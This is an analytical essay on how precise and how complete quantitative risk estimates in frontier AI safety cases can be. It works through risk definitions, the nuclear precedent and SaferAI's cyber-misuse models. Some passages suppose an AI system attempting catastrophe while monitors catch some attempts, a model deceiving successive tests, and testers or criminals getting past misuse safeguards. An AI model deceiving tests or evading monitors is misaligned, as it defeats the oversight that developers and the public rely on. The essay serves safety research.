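# Quantitative risk estimates in frontier AI safety cases: how precise they can be and how much they must cover

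## What a safety case claims and where numbers enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. It later spread to railways, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft. Since 2024 it has also spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them.

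The harms at issue are catastrophes that kill thousands of people or more, or cause billions of dollars in economic damage, because someone misuses an AI system or the system escapes its developers' control. Engineers in older industries often estimate the probability of accidents that large. AI has no record of such accidents to base estimates on, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether estimates are useful for AI and, if so, how precise they can be.

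### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a short case for a hypothetical language model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer claims that the model has a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It argues that the model is incapable of causing such harm because it crosses none of the "red lines" that experts have drawn for dangerous capabilities. As evidence the developer offers the record of the expert consultation, the results of capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system do harm) and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The case applies only within that forecast, so the developer has to write a new one if the model improves further. Reviewers presume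 the system unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues do not say that this sketch would be sound. It offers a qualitative argument for a numerical claim. Capability tests show a model failing at certain tasks, but nothing on the list of evidence shows how to get from "crosses no red line" to "less than one in ten million a year".

Inability is one of four arguments that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Safety Cases*. The others are control (the system could do harm, but monitoring and restrictions stop it), trustworthiness (it could do harm but reliably does not) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). They expect developers to rely on the later arguments in this list as systems grow more powerful. Feakins and colleagues criticize this whole literature for starting its arguments at deployment. They point out that an aircraft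 engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the case for it. The criticism is fair for much of the work, but Buhl and colleagues do ask developers to begin the case during training and keep revising it after release.

### What "risk" means

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of nuclear risk analysis, uses the ocean to illustrate the difference. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is far greater in a rowboat than in a liner. Similarly, a model's ability to help plan an attack is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

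To analyse risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer gives a triplet of scenario *s*, probability *p* and damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same value as one certain death. They prefer a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of that much or more. To build it, they order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a single point on such a curve. A system could meet that limit and still have a 5% yearly chance of an event that kills 900 people.

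Kaplan and Garrick define probability in a way that applies even to events that have never happened. They distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed set numbered 1 to 1,000. People can therefore assign a probability when data are lacking, but the figure then depends on what they know. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

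A risk estimate must state the probability of a harm, the size of that harm and the period covered, and the figure is unusable if any of these is missing. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) illustrate this with a weather forecast in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A "40 percent chance of rain" is ambiguous until the forecaster defines the event, for instance as rain at some point during the day. With AI the ambiguity can be enormous. If each conversation with a model carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, and users hold a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%.

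Severity must be defined with the same care. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this means a model with a badly specified goal is not a hazard until it causes billions of dollars in damage. The system must be defined too, because a model behind a monitored interface and the same model with freely downloadable weights are different systems for this purpose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a worked example in which a system is judged acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. The example gives neither a period nor a severity, so readers can't tell what the score means. A score of 0.18 may be acceptable if it is the share of minor test failures, but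 not if it is the yearly chance of mass death.

### Compared with what?

Finally, a risk estimate should state its baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people would be 10 in 100,000 without AI, existing models raise it to 14, and a new model would raise it to 15. The new model's developer could truthfully report the total risk of 15 in 100,000, the 5 in 100,000 added by AI as a whole, or the 1 in 100,000 added by the new model when its rivals are already available.

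That last figure is the marginal risk, which is useful because it isolates what the developer's decision changes. It may also be easier to estimate, since an error that affects both sides of a comparison can partly cancel out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists non-inferiority tests among the tools for such comparisons. These test whether a new system is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Buhl and colleagues note a precedent in self-driving cars, where developers commonly set out to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

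But marginal risk can stay small while total risk grows. Ten releases that each add 1 in 100,000 would all pass a marginal limit of 2 in 100,000, yet together they would double an original risk of 1 in 10,000. A system's marginal risk can also change because of what competitors do, even if the system itself stays the same. Clymer and colleagues include a baseline in their definition of causing a catastrophe, which counts only events that would have been unlikely without the developer's own AI systems. Read literally, this definition would not count a catastrophe in which the developer's model helped an attacker if a rival's model would have helped just as much. Kaplan and Garrick were already wary of "relative risk" in 1981. They wrote that engineers had turned to it when they had little confidence in the separate risks of two designs, and that it was better to estimate both risks with their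 uncertainty and compare them.

### Where a number can stand

Numbers enter a safety case most conspicuously in its top claim. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a safety case requires the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during the deployment window to fall below an acceptable limit (a risk threshold), such as 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in ten million per year. If the deployment window is a year, the second limit is ten thousand times stricter, for catastrophes of roughly similar size. Both figures are illustrations that the papers don't derive, but evidence that comfortably met the looser limit could fall far short of the stricter one.

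A number can also stand at an intermediate step. Clymer and colleagues discuss an AI system that tries to cause a catastrophe on its own, under a developer who will withdraw every system as soon as one attempt comes to light. Two quantities then matter: the chance that there is any competent attempt at all, and the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the second is

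P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose monitors catch 49% of attempts in tests, 1% succeed, and the rest fail unnoticed. The formula gives 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%. If the chance of any competent attempt is 5%, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, which equals the illustrative limit. Experiments could provide the 49% and the 1%, but not the 5%, or at least not in the same way. The final estimate is proportional to that 5%, so doubling it would double the estimated risk.

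Such figures are optional in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues. A developer draws the case as a tree of claims and may, if it wishes, give each claim a probability of being valid. It then combines them by the ordinary rules:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The conditional terms, P(A | B) and P(A | not B), matter because claims in a safety case tend to fail together. A model that can deceive one test may well deceive the next. Some claims can also be false without anyone being harmed. If the claim "our training methods bring out the model's full abilities" is false, the argument is weaker but there may be no harm, whereas if "the model's weights stay on the company's servers" is false, something dangerous has happened. Provided that the claims together imply safety, the probability that at least one is false is therefore an upper limit on the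 chance of catastrophe rather than an estimate of it.

Finally, a number can express confidence in the argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty, and who can therefore add "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the reliability of the forecaster's method, and it would apply equally if the forecast were itself a probability. In the claim "we are 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%", the 0.1% is therefore a limit on the risk, while the 95% is the confidence in the argument for that limit.

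A safety case can also be entirely qualitative. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of existing analyses for frontier AI are qualitative, and they suspect that many quantitative methods from older industries will work poorly for systems with this much uncertainty.

### Precision, calibration and coverage

People who call a risk estimate "good" may mean that it is precise, well calibrated, or broad in coverage. An estimate is precise if it gives a narrow range for the true value. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated person gives many ranges with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Coverage is the share of the total risk that comes from hazards the analysis includes.

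Suppose an AI system's true yearly risks of a catastrophe were known, though in practice they never are. The risk is 2 in 100,000 from cyberattacks, 5 in 100,000 from biological weapons and 3 in 100,000 from loss of control. Ignoring overlaps, the total is 10 in 100,000, and the limit is 5 in 100,000. Three analysts each give a 90% range.

| Analyst | Hazards included | Range, per 100,000 a year | Coverage | Contains the true value for those hazards? |
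|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cyberattacks | 1.8 to 2.2 | 20% | Yes |
| Ben | All three | 2 to 50 | 100% | Yes |
| Cleo | All three | 0.9 to 1.1 | 100% | No |

Cleo's range is narrow and covers all the risks, but it is wrong. Her one miss and the others' hits don't show who is well calibrated, because calibration can be judged only over many estimates. Ana made no mistake about cyberattacks, but a board would make one if it compared her 2.2 with the limit of 5 and approved a system whose risk is twice that limit. Ben's range would not mislead the board in that way, but it runs from well below the limit to ten times the limit, so it cannot justify approval either.

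In practice nobody can fill in the coverage column, because its denominator includes hazards that no one has thought of. Any statement about coverage is therefore a judgement.

### Inputs, structure and completeness

Ana, Ben and Cleo could be unsure for different reasons, which have different remedies. One reason is doubt about the inputs to a calculation, such as the 1% success rate for attempts. Kaplan and Garrick handle this doubt by replacing each single frequency with a spread of possible frequencies, weighted by probability. More data narrows the spread. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, which an analyst can use to state, for example, that she is 90% confident that damage of a given size occurs at or below a given rate.

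Doubt about structure concerns the form of the calculation, and more data on the inputs does not reduce it. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a naive analyst treats a company's AI deployment as *n* separate systems, each with an independent probability *p* of causing catastrophe, so that the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand systems and a *p* of one in 100,000, that comes to about 1%. The true figure could be lower, because the developer may see a failed attempt and shut everything down, or higher, because many systems may act at once and overwhelm the people who monitor them. The formula leaves out both possibilities, so it would give the wrong answer even if the analyst knew *p* precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI nascent compared with other safety-critical sectors, so this kind of doubt should be given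 a lot of weight.

Doubt about completeness concerns the scenarios missing from the list. A wrong input can make the estimate too high or too low, but an omitted source of harm can only make it too low. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that any list of scenarios is finite and that an accident may follow one that nobody listed. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that the objection applies just as much to whatever society does instead of building reactors. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no unlisted scenario has occurred in the years of experience so far.

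This answer is useful because it replaces a vague worry with a quantity that people can argue about. It makes explicit the remainder, the part of an estimate that covers hazards nobody has listed. But its strength depends on the years of experience behind it. A fleet of similar reactors builds up a record that is evidence about the next reactor. A new AI model has a short record, and the lack of incidents with weaker models is fairly weak evidence of what a stronger one can do.

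There are three main views about what developers should do in this situation. The first is that they should build detailed numerical models of the most important risk scenarios, estimate each step from tests and expert judgement, and carry the uncertainty through to the result. The second is that they should put at least a rough figure on every hazard, including those outside the main scenarios, before refining any of them, because the risk a precise analysis leaves out may be larger than all the risk it covers. The third, held by sceptics, is that nobody can yet give a probability of AI catastrophe that should influence a decision, and that a safety case should rest on tested capabilities, safeguards and reasoned argument instead.

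## The case for detailed numerical models of harm

SaferAI, a research organisation that also rates AI companies on how they manage risk, makes the most developed case for detailed numerical models. It first criticises capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. SaferAI argues that a company that sets such a threshold has in effect decided how much risk it will accept, without disclosing the amount.

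*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a kind of conversation that SaferAI's staff say they often encounter. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because they leave open an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that attack at about 5% and finds this acceptable because they think inaction would be at least as risky. Once the 5% is stated, the two can argue about whether it is right and whether anyone should accept it. (It implies at least 50,000 expected deaths, which the second person may not have worked out.) Capability tests alone would settle neither question. SaferAI suspects that some companies already make such estimates but keep them private because numbers seem unserious. If so, outsiders cannot challenge the estimates.

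Numbers also make it easier to find out that a forecast was wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply yearly damage by ten. If damage then stays flat, reviewers know to look for a mistake. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage is consistent with almost any outcome. Reviewers can also compare a numerical risk estimate with a limit. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A benchmark score can't be compared with such a limit, because the score measures ability and the limit concerns harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

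Some of the benefits that SaferAI claims don't depend on numbers. Writing down who might attack whom, and by what steps, already exposes assumptions, and Murray and colleagues think the scenarios have substantial value before anyone quantifies them. The case for quantifying them has to rest on the added ability to compare estimates with risk limits and actual events, and to tell which step contributes most to the risk.

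### The reactor precedent

SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. American regulators at first defended reactor safety in qualitative terms, arguing that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident and so keep the public from harm. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, which required estimating its probability. At the outset, one technical adviser questioned whether anyone should attempt this before they really knew how. The resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, traced accidents through branching sequences of equipment failures and human errors and estimated how likely each was.

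There was good reason to doubt the accident probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study. The study put their uncertainty at roughly a factor of five in either direction. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error ranges were in general greatly understated. The group still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

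Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and these caused the accident. The Commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, and probabilistic risk assessment became a foundation of nuclear regulation.

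*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that poor first estimates can still be worth publishing, because they force experts to reveal their methods and so invite correction. The history supports this, but it also suggests that WASH-1400 was more useful for identifying where accidents start than for measuring how often they happen. Its ranking of causes looked good after the 1979 accident, though that was only one accident. By then, reviewers had rejected its error ranges and the regulator had disowned its total risk estimate. This is a problem for a safety case whose top claim is "the risk is below one in ten million per year", because that claim depends on the total.

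AI may also be unlike a reactor. Engineers design a reactor from parts, and can estimate how often valves stick by testing one many times. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody builds a current AI model from parts that people have designed and can interpret one by one, so an analyst has no comparable list of components. Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, expects that safety decisions during a period of explosive AI progress will look more like wartime decisions than power plant risk assessments, because the people making them will face adversaries, very complex systems and no safe option within reach. He suggests that AI risk reports should perhaps devote less space to assessing safeguards as a reactor analysis would, and more to how much feedback from reality a company will get before its mistakes become irreversible.

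### From a scenario to a sum of money

The method of Murray and colleagues is easiest to follow from its formula. For each scenario,

risk = frequency of attacks × probability of success × harm per successful attack

They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI might bring in new attackers or lead existing ones to make more attempts. The table applies the formula to invented figures for one type of extortion.

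| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 54% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $180 million | 3.6 | 100% |

The last column shows how much each factor contributes to the risk. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. For the chance of success, that is ln 2 / ln 3.6, or 54%. A defender who believed these figures would work on making attacks fail before trying to reduce the number of people who attempt them.

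Getting to such a table takes six steps. Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. They then break each scenario into factors. In cyberattacks the chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through several stages, such as gaining entry and then moving from one machine to another. Writing *B* for the AI's benchmark score and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for success at each stage,

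P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Small increases at each stage compound quickly under this formula. Five stages at 55% each give the 5% in the table, and raising every stage to 63% gives the 10%.

Next the analysts estimate a baseline, the values of all the factors when attackers get no useful help from AI. The difference between the baseline and the later estimates is the uplift, the increase in attackers' success and reach due to AI. Fourth, the analysts choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, and fifth, they ask experts what a given score on an indicator would mean for each factor. Finally, in a procedure called Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, many thousands of times, to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

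Murray and colleagues want the method to work for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks. They don't claim it suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, where effects cascade over years.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

The first full application is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Its nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to an elite state unit that steals weapons designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, although they note that an attack on infrastructure could also kill people.

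The researchers chose the scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts, partly because such attacks had happened often before. This keeps the models close to evidence, but it also means the scenarios don't represent everything AI might make possible. The researchers say that an entirely new kind of AI-enabled attack would require a different approach.

The baselines draw on police and government reports, press coverage and figures from security companies. These sources have a bias that is hard to remove, because attackers publish very little, mostly about attacks that worked, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Neither group can say much about how many attempts failed. One expert reviewed each baseline.

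Two benchmarks, chosen from more than twenty, measure AI ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert looks at one task and estimates a factor, assuming that attackers have an AI that can do that task and all the easier ones.

Real systems can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five of 47 tasks in the hardest mode. In their difficulty ranking, which starts from the easiest task, those five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Their procedure adds these ranks to get 113, then finds the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would exceed the limit, the model treats the agent as able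 to solve the fourteen easiest tasks. The agent had actually solved two of those fourteen, plus three much harder ones that the model treats as unsolved. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and explain it in full, so readers can challenge it. It also shows how much an input that looks like a measurement can depend on judgement.

They took only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, to a panel of human experts. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The panel followed expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the specialists gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed one another's reasoning in an online meeting led by experienced forecasters,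 and afterwards privately made every estimate again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert was asked for 50 estimates per round. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

At that rate, all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000. A frontier developer can afford that, and could run several panels at once. It would have more trouble finding people who understand both AI and cybercrime and will spend weeks answering such questions.

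The experts' discussions show what SaferAI means by making disagreement specific. Some experts doubted that AI would affect the number of attackers much, because a newcomer's main obstacle is getting a criminal network to accept him. LockBit, one such network, asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to reuse old code instead of joining a network. On the chance that a victim pays, the experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. Someone could investigate these questions, unlike the broad question of how dangerous AI is for cybersecurity.

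The experts expected damage to rise with AI ability, and they grew less certain of their estimates as ability rose. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, although this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1. In their distribution for total damage, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average above three quarters of the simulated outcomes. A safety case that reported only the expected damage would therefore depend heavily on the values that experts find hardest to judge. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately, and they suspect that decision-makers would rather know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. Reporting that chance would also bring the output closer to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

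Nobody knows how accurate the nine experts were, because there are no true values to compare their answers with. The study tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group average, as one would hope. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert overlooked the baseline and gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value for attackers without AI.

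### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the experts' place. It played five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values. The paper reports results at two levels of AI ability: that of the best systems with available scores in autumn 2025, and that of a hypothetical system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

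At the lower level, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for the amateur fraudster, whom AI helps to research victims and write personalised emails. At the higher level, damage rose considerably further. No single factor explained the increases. More attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any scenario, and the reasons the language model gave for this included the greater danger of arrest. The results showed no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no clear sign that it leads ransomware groups to move from small companies to large ones.

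They could compare the language model's estimates with people's only for the ransomware scenario, which both had estimated. The two agreed well on probabilities, differing by under 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities, the model's figures were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk was larger, in the extreme case by more than a factor of ten. They conclude that the totals in the other scenarios may be systematically too low.

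The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce damage, ransomware against large companies and espionage by elite state units, point to a further problem. The language model did argue that AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and get in their way. But it also tended to replace a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities, the authors use a distribution with lower limit *a*, most likely value *m* and upper limit *b*, whose mean is

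μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has limits of 1 and 27 and a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of 6. The language model's estimate of the quantity with AI raises the most likely value to 3 but has limits of 2 and 4. The mean then falls by half, to 3, even though the most likely value has risen.

Murray and colleagues noticed this effect themselves and also blame it for apparent reductions in single factors in several other scenarios. They present the exact numbers as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on them, but hope the results can guide priorities. Even that seems optimistic for the eight scenarios without a human panel. If the way a language model expresses uncertainty can reverse the direction of a result, a defender shouldn't rely on the results to decide which attack to worry about first. The ransomware scenario is better supported,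 and its risk model gives the kind of detail that SaferAI promises. In its estimates, attackers without AI are more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving between machines, but the order reverses with the AI of late 2025.

### A number inside the safety argument

Murray and colleagues distinguish risk models from safety cases. A risk model traces the chain of causes from a hazard to a harm, while a safety case sets out the chain of reasons for a claim. They see risk models as evidence for safety cases, for instance for the claim that a developer has identified and estimated all key hazards. Touzet and colleagues also want developers to use risk models in safety cases, and warn them against treating a safety case as a substitute for a risk model.

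*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) includes a numerical risk estimate in its safety case. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant poses little risk because its safeguards make misuse difficult. It hires people to try to get past the safeguards and records how much effort they need. It enters that effort into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the difficulty deters people who would otherwise misuse the assistant, and how much risk remains. The developer repeats this process after release. If the safeguards become easier to evade, the estimated risk rises, and the developer can respond before the safety case stops being valid.

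This supplies something the cyber study leaves out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, on the grounds that determined people can still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They suggest that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gains such access. In the invented example above, AI without safeguards raises yearly damage by $130 million. If safeguards keep three quarters of the attackers from using it, and those attackers continue their attacks as before, the increase is about $33 million. If someone then publishes a way around the safeguards and 90% of attackers gain access, the increase is $117 million. A capability test would have shown no change, because the AI system itself stayed the same.

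In an uplift model, a developer can measure how much effort its testers needed, but must still judge how many criminals that effort would put off and how hard criminals would try. This judgement is narrower than one covering the whole chain from benchmark score to damage, and the developer can update the result with each round of tests. For a decision about one company's safeguards, these are real advantages over a model of worldwide ransomware.

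### Asking about steps or about totals

In an online discussion with Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the cyber study, a commenter proposed showing experts the new AI system, with everything known about what it can do, and asking them directly for the median yearly damage. The commenter expected this to produce better estimates than multiplying answers about single steps, especially when benchmark scores provide little information about the system. He still wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit calculations if they liked, so that others could audit the explanations. But he thought the calculation itself contributes much more to a risk estimate for a reactor than to one for cybercrime, where profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses lead victims to improve their defences.

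Krys replied that experts had told SaferAI narrow questions are easier to reason about, and that they agree more readily on the answers. Estimating the total directly also loses the breakdown by factor, which is one of the main reasons for building the model. But he conceded that SaferAI doesn't know whether better answers to the narrow questions still produce a better total once they are multiplied together.

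The commenter objected that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. By using only their answers on the steps, he argued, the organisers replace that disagreement with their own formula, which most of the experts might reject, and so report too little uncertainty.

This seems right but incomplete. In the terms of the previous section, stepwise questions capture doubt about inputs but hide doubt about structure. Krys reasonably answers that experts who give different totals may just have different scenarios in mind. One imagines ransomware against dentists and another against hospitals, and neither says so. Narrow questions get everyone to estimate the same thing. He allows that varied private interpretations might even be useful, as they are when forecasters average many independent guesses, but says SaferAI hasn't tested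 this.

Krys also cites older research in favour of breaking an estimate into steps. *Uncertain Judgments*, a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, refers to several studies, including O'Hagan (1988) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), as evidence that detailed questions lead to better estimates than a single question about the overall distribution. He warns, with good reason, that the studies are old and may not apply to this type of model. Breaking a question down helps if people know more about the parts than about the whole, and if whoever combines the parts knows how they fit together. The first condition holds only partly here, since some experts complained that the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. The commenter disputes the second, and studies in which the correct way to combine the parts was never in doubt would not help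 to settle the dispute.

SaferAI could test which approach is more accurate by randomly assigning experts to estimate either the steps or the total for the same scenario, then waiting a year to see which group came closer. Krys says that SaferAI would like to use both approaches in future, with the direct estimates as a check on the detailed model, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer that uses a stepwise model in a safety case would do well to ask the same experts for a total at the end, and to tell reviewers if the two answers differ by, say, a factor of ten.

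### What the models hold fixed

The commenter's examples of profitable attacks and better defences bear on two simplifications that SaferAI admits. One is that the model treats its parameters as independent, with two exceptions: the stages of an attack depend on one another, as the formula for success shows, and each simulation uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's figures stay together. Krys describes this independence as a limiting assumption, and it matters when high values tend to occur together. Suppose the number of successful attacks in a year is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and the cost per attack is equally likely to be $100,000 or $300,000. If the two are independent, the expected damage is 200 × $200,000, or $40 million. If costly attacks attract more attackers, so that the high values always coincide, it is $50 million, and the chance of the worst outcome doubles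 from a quarter to a half. Statistical tools can represent such links, but they need further parameters that someone would have to estimate, and Krys is not sure that poor estimates would be better than none.

The other simplification is to assume that defenders do nothing new. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, which may well be true at first. But the assumption becomes implausible over a longer period, because companies can use AI to find their own weaknesses, and insurers and governments will react if losses mount.

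A safety case should not use this estimate as an upper limit on the risk. Assuming fixed defences makes the estimate too high, but relying on language models probably makes it too low, and links between factors could also raise the true figure. These errors may not cancel, and nobody has shown which are larger.

The most serious gap is that SaferAI has not yet compared its cyber models with records of real incidents, which it considers essential. Cybercrime suits such a comparison because attacks are frequent and the financial losses are eventually counted. Murray and colleagues point out that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, and that the absence of recent biological attacks gives only an upper limit. SaferAI is nevertheless now extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Krys says SaferAI is taking a very different, more qualitative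 approach to loss of control, which the original method was also meant to cover.

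## The case for rough estimates that cover every hazard

A developer whose safety case relied on SaferAI's finished models would know a fair amount about ransomware but have no figure for biological weapons or loss of control. The second view of risk estimates holds that a developer should put a rough figure on everything that contributes to a system's total risk before refining any part of it, because whether the system is safe enough to release depends on that total.

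Suppose an analyst has modelled one hazard in detail and puts its risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, give or take 20%. For all other hazards combined, she has only a guess of 1 in 1,000 a year, which could be three times too high or too low. In units of 1 in 100,000, the modelled hazard contributes 10 and the others 100, so the total is 110. Learning the modelled hazard's risk exactly would change the total by at most 2, or about 2%. The uncertainty in the guess alone could put the total anywhere between 43 and 310. Even a modest improvement in the guess, from a factor of three to a factor of two, would narrow that range to between 60 and 210.

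The opposite can also happen. Suppose the limit on total risk is 100, the modelled hazard is estimated at 90, again give or take 20%, and the remainder is estimated at only 5, to within a factor of three.

| | Modelled hazard | Remainder | Total | Total if she learns the modelled risk is exactly as estimated | Total if she learns the remainder is exactly as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder dominates | 10 (8 to 12) | 100 (33 to 300) | 41 to 312 | 43 to 310 | 108 to 112 |
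| Modelled hazard dominates | 90 (72 to 108) | 5 (1.7 to 15) | 74 to 123 | 92 to 105 | 77 to 113 |

In the second case, knowing the modelled hazard exactly would settle the decision if the figure were below 85 or above about 98, but knowing the remainder exactly never could, because uncertainty about the modelled hazard could still put the total on either side of the limit. Here the analyst should improve the model, as SaferAI recommends.

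Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends as much on the limit as on the uncertainty. It is good enough whenever its whole range falls on one side of the limit, and this is the best argument for starting with a rough estimate. In the first case, a limit of 1% a year would make further work unnecessary, since the whole range lies below it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million, which the modelled hazard alone would exceed by a factor of a thousand.

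A developer cannot tell from this arithmetic which case it is in. Coverage matters more in the first example because the remainder is assumed to be ten times the modelled risk. If the remainder were 1 in 100,000, precision would matter more. The argument for coverage therefore requires evidence that lists of AI hazards leave out a lot of risk, and some way to estimate how much.

### More than a list of hazards

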